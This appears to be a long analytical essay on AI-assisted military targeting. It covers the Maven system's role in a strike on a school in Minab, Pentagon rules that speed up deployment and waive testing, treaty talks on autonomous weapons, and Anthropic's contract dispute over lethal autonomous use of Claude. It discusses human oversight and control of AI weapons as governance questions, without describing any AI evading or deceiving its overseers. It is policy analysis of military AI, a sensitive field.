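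It is harder to say how much agency Maven had, because the anonymous accounts lead to different answers. An alarm from Maven might have saved the school if staff were waiting for one, but it might have changed nothing if officials were already bypassing warnings about old intelligence. Both accounts could be true of different people.

An essay that Palestina Komitee reposted makes a stronger case against the software without blaming it for the original mistake. It argues that the neglect of the record became deadly because others had made targeting so fast. For example, suppose one military building in 200 becomes civilian each year, and a force has 1,000 targets with five-year-old records. About 25 of those records will be wrong. If the force strikes 50 targets a day, it will hit roughly one of the 25 on the first day. If it learns of the mistake that evening, it can stop and recheck the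 other 950 targets. If it strikes all 1,000 in a day, it will hit all 25 before it can learn of any mistake.

One of CNN's sources said that officials knew within days how the Minab mistake had happened. By then, US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets. Maven made that pace possible by reducing work on target lists from hours to minutes, but it did not require it. Commanders chose to use the time saved to strike a very large number of targets on the first day rather than to get new images of old sites.

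In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that the systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that armies use such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. His criticism applies to the people who set that goal, since a system built to find targets will not indicate when a commander has enough.

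### Changes to Maven and the unpublished investigation

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is in civilian use. The military also uses more public information and has tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets.

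These changes give the machine more influence, but could also give analysts more agency, because a flag based on a recent picture is evidence they did not have before. Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so unless a person updates the record, the old entry will be there the next time someone draws up a list. Staff may also rely on Maven's new checks as uncritically as some reportedly relied on checks it didn't perform in February.

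The Pentagon's own findings could settle much of this. On 13 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said an officer would carry out a command investigation, an administrative inquiry that Just Security distinguishes from the UN's. Members of Congress say the investigator, a general from outside Central Command, submitted a first version in April. In May, Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end". KEYT reported in July that Central Command had kept the first version since April.

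Bloomberg reported on 15 October that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News, citing Bloomberg, says the report attributes the strike to flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and overreliance on AI. By 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date. The UN mission had found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, but the State Department dismissed that finding as not credible.

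### New models within 30 days

Seven weeks before the strike, Hegseth issued an AI strategy that aims to put new software into use much faster. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the department should be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and this is to be a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, including those for testing and certification.

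If a proper test of a new model takes 60 days, the department can miss its target, shorten the test, finish it after people have started using the model, or ask the board for a waiver. The law article *Governance as a "Blocker"* argues that the strategy turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception. Hegseth defends the strategy in a speech that Air University reports, saying that barriers such as testing and contracting are now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". His argument has some merit, because soldiers who wait a year for approval keep using older software that may make more mistakes. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy, think that many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago.

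On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that also calls for speed. The public text of The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for the most advanced models to be available "without delay" and gives agencies 120 days to update their procurement processes. It does not contain the one-month deadline for deploying new models that Kane and Chaudhry report.

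The memorandum also requires AI to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This resembles the part of the AutoPractices definition about being able to act, but a person who corrects a system only after a mistaken attack would seem to satisfy the memorandum's definition.

Agencies had the same 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI and to set up a training curriculum. A company that released a model on 6 June and met the January target would have put it into use by 6 July, almost three months before that deadline. Older tests still existed, but Kane and Chaudhry argue that they suit software that does one task and doesn't change, not models that do many tasks and change constantly.

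Operators also need time to learn what a new model gets wrong, especially if it is so accurate that they rarely see an error. If a new version replaces it after a month or two, some of what they learned may no longer apply. Kane and Chaudhry warn that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates can lead people to trust a model too much, but also expect operators to distrust and bypass a model whose failures nobody has studied. More frequent updates could therefore cause both automation bias and algorithm aversion.

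The Pentagon may not have enough people to keep up with the testing. In May it increased the number of companies that can supply advanced AI for its most secret networks from one to eight, but according to Kane and Chaudhry, it did not expand its evaluation staff or facilities to match. An audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, found that the Pentagon's AI oversight office was 70 per cent understaffed and that nearly half of its plan for responsible AI was unfinished, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026).

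In May, with the Minab report still unpublished, Stanley told Congress that the question about AI-enabled warfare was no longer whether it works but how to extend it to more than three million users. Maven helped US forces strike targets at a remarkable rate, but that does not show that it works if working includes sparing civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analyzed early US military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm, although today's software is much more capable.

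Under the January strategy, officials must also report each month on how quickly they deploy new AI. A unit that kept its old model for another month while its operators learned what mistakes the new one makes would look slow by that measure.

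## Rules that require a minimum of human judgement

A rule can stop a unit from dropping human checks to act faster, but only if the rule requires a check that matters. An army that wants to regulate drones that attack vehicles could require an operator to approve every attack. It could also guarantee the operator a recent picture, two minutes to study it and a working abort button. Or it could restrict the drone to searching for tanks in four square kilometres of open country for at most ten minutes.

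A unit that approves each target after 20 seconds already obeys the approval rule, so the rule would not move its practice along Bode's spectrum. Guaranteeing two minutes would move it towards the human end, provided that someone reads the logs. The search limits would not help the operator, but the officer who plans the flight would know much better what the drone was likely to hit.

### What the current texts require

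The main texts and public statements differ both in what they ask of people and in which systems they cover.

| Text or statement | What it asks for | Decision-support systems | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Only functions built into a weapon | Internal Pentagon policy |
| UN expert group's draft text (2026) | Human judgement and control, with specific measures to secure them | Not covered | Draft |
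| Geneva decision (November 2026) | Nothing yet | Not covered | Instruction to write an instrument by consensus |
| US account of talks with China (November 2026) | Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | Covered, if taken literally | Spoken remark |
| Chinese account of the same talks | AI "always under human control" | Covered, if taken literally | China's own summary |

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires an "appropriate" level of human judgement. That can be a decision a commander makes long before launch, so the directive does not require a human in the loop, although people often think it does. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this review crew-supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks, such as Phalanx. The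 deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

The directive is not a statute, so Pentagon leaders can rewrite it without Congress, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive parts of it. A Senate panel approved rules on the subject in mid-2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), and these would be harder to waive if they became law. By July, no revision of the directive had settled what it covers. That month, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for an update because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

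The UN draft comes from a group of government experts who have discussed autonomous weapons for years. A 2025 version called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration. Bode (2026), in *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*, cites paragraph 20 of the 2026 version, which contains specific measures for putting such judgement and control into practice. The text does not state their purpose, but Bode thinks they are meant to keep human control from becoming nominal. If so, the draft comes closer than the other texts to requiring a person who can decide differently.

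The experts work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose member states met in Geneva in November to decide what should happen next. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had proposed completing a draft treaty by 2028, and that 163 countries had just voted for a UN resolution that showed broad support for controls. Halfway through the conference, 98 states favoured binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

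The CCW works by consensus, however, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. On 21 November, after an all-night session, the conference settled for asking states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which draws on the Guardian. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American as well as Russian opposition. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the experts have two years to write the text. The experts also need consensus, so the states that blocked a treaty mandate can block any wording they oppose.

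Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in the same month. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), quotes the Chinese wording about human control.

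Unlike the directive and the UN draft, both statements, taken literally, apply to a targeting cell that uses Maven. But an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male also counts as "involved". "Control" could require more, depending on what the two governments mean by it.

The most detailed texts therefore do not cover the practices that caused the most concern in Gaza and Iran, where software proposed targets and people approved them. The general law of war still applies to every attack, whether a person or software proposed the target. It governs what people may attack, but does not specify how much time a reviewer must have to assess a target or what evidence the reviewer must see.

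### Anthropic's attempt to set a limit by contract

Anthropic tried to impose a stricter limit on autonomous weapons than the directive does. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

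Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had other suppliers, which would never hold "any veto power" over it.

The wording mattered because American law does not ban autonomous weapons. Under the Pentagon's clause, the military could have let Claude select and attack targets once the weapon had passed any review the directive required. Anthropic's clause ruled this out even if the weapon passed.

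Neither clause would have helped the reviewers in a targeting cell much. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. Central Command reportedly used Claude to generate and prioritise targets in Iran, which would apparently have complied with the ban on autonomous warfare as long as people approved the attacks.

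Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, or he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude companies whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. He also raised the possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

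Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because they rested on different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. It accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, but found no good reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage Claude. The company had no access to the model once it was running in a national security system, could not see directly how the Pentagon used it, and could enforce the limits only through a contract.

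Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September, ruling 2–1 under a broader 2018 law. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. A supplier could therefore create a risk even with "noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deception and sabotage, and did not apply to a company that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

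On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Until it rules, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the best argument for the Pentagon, that a commander cannot plan around essential software if its supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A commander who has built an operation around Claude does need to know that it will work. The California court found that Anthropic could not switch off a version already in use, which weakens the argument as it applies to that version, but uncertainty about the next version remains.

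Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable". That concern is a reason for the Pentagon to be wary of the supplier, and at least as good a reason to require a person's approval before the model fires.

A contract is a weak way to guarantee human judgement. Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon was complying, and the Pentagon could turn to another company, so such a limit lasts only if every capable supplier insists on it. It also seems odd to leave this requirement to a company's sales terms when Congress could set it for all suppliers at once.

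### What the minimum is for

International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. It also prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, a rule known as proportionality. Software can help a great deal with distinction when the target is a tank or a radar. Proportionality is harder to automate because civilian harm and military advantage are different kinds of things, and military advantage depends on the commander's plans. For example, destroying a bridge may bring a much greater advantage on the day an enemy brigade is due to cross it than on the day before, but a sensor cannot detect that change if the bridge looks the same on both days.

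A programmer could give the software a limit on civilian deaths for each kind of target, as the Israeli army reportedly did. Somebody would then be making one judgement for thousands of different houses. The legal argument therefore supports requiring that each attack be judged by someone who knows enough about it, though that person need not be the one who fires.

Another reason to require a minimum of human judgement is that somebody should answer for a wrongful death. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) argues that a sufficiently autonomous weapon would make this impossible, because its programmers could not have foreseen what it did, its commander could not have controlled it, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The gap is easy to exaggerate, because a commander who releases a weapon without knowing what it will attack is already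 at fault for taking the risk. But when everyone involved took reasonable care and the weapon still killed civilians, it is hard to say who deserves blame.

Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes the opposite problem, in which the blame falls on someone who could not have prevented the harm. Elish compares the nearest human operator to the crumple zone that absorbs the force of a crash to protect a car's driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. One case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light indicated that the system had signaled a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. Much of the blame still went to the operators who had believed it was shut.

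A rule that requires only a person's presence can turn a responsibility gap, where nobody can be held responsible, into a moral crumple zone, where an operator is blamed for something they had little control over. Investigators will always be able to identify who gave the approval, even if that person had a few seconds, a misleading label and orders to keep up with the target list. To avoid this, the rule has to guarantee the operator time, evidence and the power to refuse, and investigators have to examine whoever set the pace as closely as they examine the operator.

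### Would a required human cost lives?

Opponents can still object that requiring a human would get more people killed. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that a robot need not shoot first to protect itself and does not act out of fear or anger. Experiments also show that people can worsen the results of good software. Douer and Meyer's students, for example, did less well with a strong system than the system did alone. If software hits the wrong target in 1 in 100 attacks, and a hurried reviewer raises that to 2 in 100, requiring the reviewer would cause 50 extra mistakes over 5,000 attacks. Each review also gives an enemy launcher more time to fire, and an enemy without such a rule can strike first.

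If the machine is more accurate, insisting on a poor human check on principle would be hard to justify to the families of those 50 targets. But the experiments tested only whether people could recognise things such as defects or faces, and proportionality requires a different kind of judgement.

Machine errors also tend to repeat. If 500 drones run the same software and it mistakes a local type of water tanker for a fuel lorry, all 500 will make that mistake until somebody notices. Five hundred soldiers would also make mistakes, but probably not all the same one. An average error rate from tests does not measure this risk. Outsiders also cannot check either side's claims against combat error rates, because none have been published.

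A sensible minimum requires commanders to give operators the means to overrule a machine, without obliging operators to overrule an accurate one. The requirement is met even when an operator with good evidence almost always agrees with the software, although the operator's causal share would be small. Douer and Meyer's results are a reason to doubt policies that merely put a human in the loop, but not a reason to take away the operator's time or evidence.

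The harm caused by delaying a strike varies so much between targets that a single rule for all of them would be a mistake. Suppose a launcher would kill ten people if it fired, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it will fire during a ten-minute review. The delay would cause 0.5 deaths on average. If the review has a 4 per cent chance of revealing that the "launcher" is a civilian lorry, and the strike would have killed 15 people, the review would prevent 0.6 deaths on average, so it is just worth doing. Delaying a strike on a factory for the same review would do almost no harm. When a missile is seconds away from a ship, no useful review is possible, and the directive's exemption for supervised defences is reasonable.

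The objection from rivalry between countries is harder to answer because no government can easily check whether another is keeping its promises. Footage of a strike seldom shows whether a person approved it, and an army can change its software overnight. A country that kept a person in every engagement could lose air or drone battles to one that did not. This is a good argument against requiring approval for each shot in the fastest kinds of combat, but it doesn't justify spending less time reviewing a proposed strike on a workshop in a city, where the enemy's reaction time hardly matters.

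Armies also have a selfish reason to want a minimum level of human judgement. A fast weapon gives little advantage if its own side is afraid to let it fire, as the US Air Force's response to the Patriot accidents showed.

### What the AutoPractices Project recommends

Governments that agree on a minimum of human judgement still have to turn it into daily routines. The AutoPractices Project works from the bottom up, on the view that what people do at work determines what a high-level principle means. Its toolkit covers nine stages of a system's life, and one of its main recommendations is to set limits on use at the start. For example, a buyer who specifies that software may rank vehicles but never people protects later operators from bad recommendations about people.

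In the June talk, Bode focused on three measures for people who use these systems. The first is cross-checking outputs against other sources, which Bode expects to catch errors and keep operators' skills from fading. The second is giving operators channels to challenge an output and to tell developers when a system is not working as planned. The third is for units to keep consistent records, so that people can share knowledge, concerns and risks up and down the chain of command.

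Suppose an analyst notices that the software keeps labelling school buses as troop carriers. Cross-checking lets the analyst reject the current label. Reporting the fault to the developers may get it corrected for every unit, and a record warns the next shift in the meantime. The measures complement one another, but they all take time, and a commander who counts targets per shift may see them as waste. Bode accepts that these measures depend on an organisation that is open to criticism.

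There is little evidence that these measures work. The project collected its recommendations from its contributors through surveys, interviews and workshops. These methods are good for learning what experienced people find useful, but they don't compare units that use a measure with units that don't. In the study by Qazi and colleagues, doctors could consult other references and still scored worse when GPT-4o misled them, so permission to cross-check may achieve little unless people also have a reason to do it. Channels to developers have worked at least once, when the 18th Airborne Corps got a failing algorithm improved after its soldiers complained. Record-keeping failed conspicuously when the note about the Minab school was missed.

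An army could test the measures without risking anyone's life. It could give similar targeting cells the same exercise, plant wrong recommendations in it, and require half of the cells to consult a second source before approving a target. If the requirement raised the share of errors caught from 40 to 60 per cent, about 100 planted errors in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference, though more would be needed if some cells were much better than others. The examiners should also record how long each group took and how many correct recommendations it rejected, because a cell could catch every error by rejecting every recommendation.
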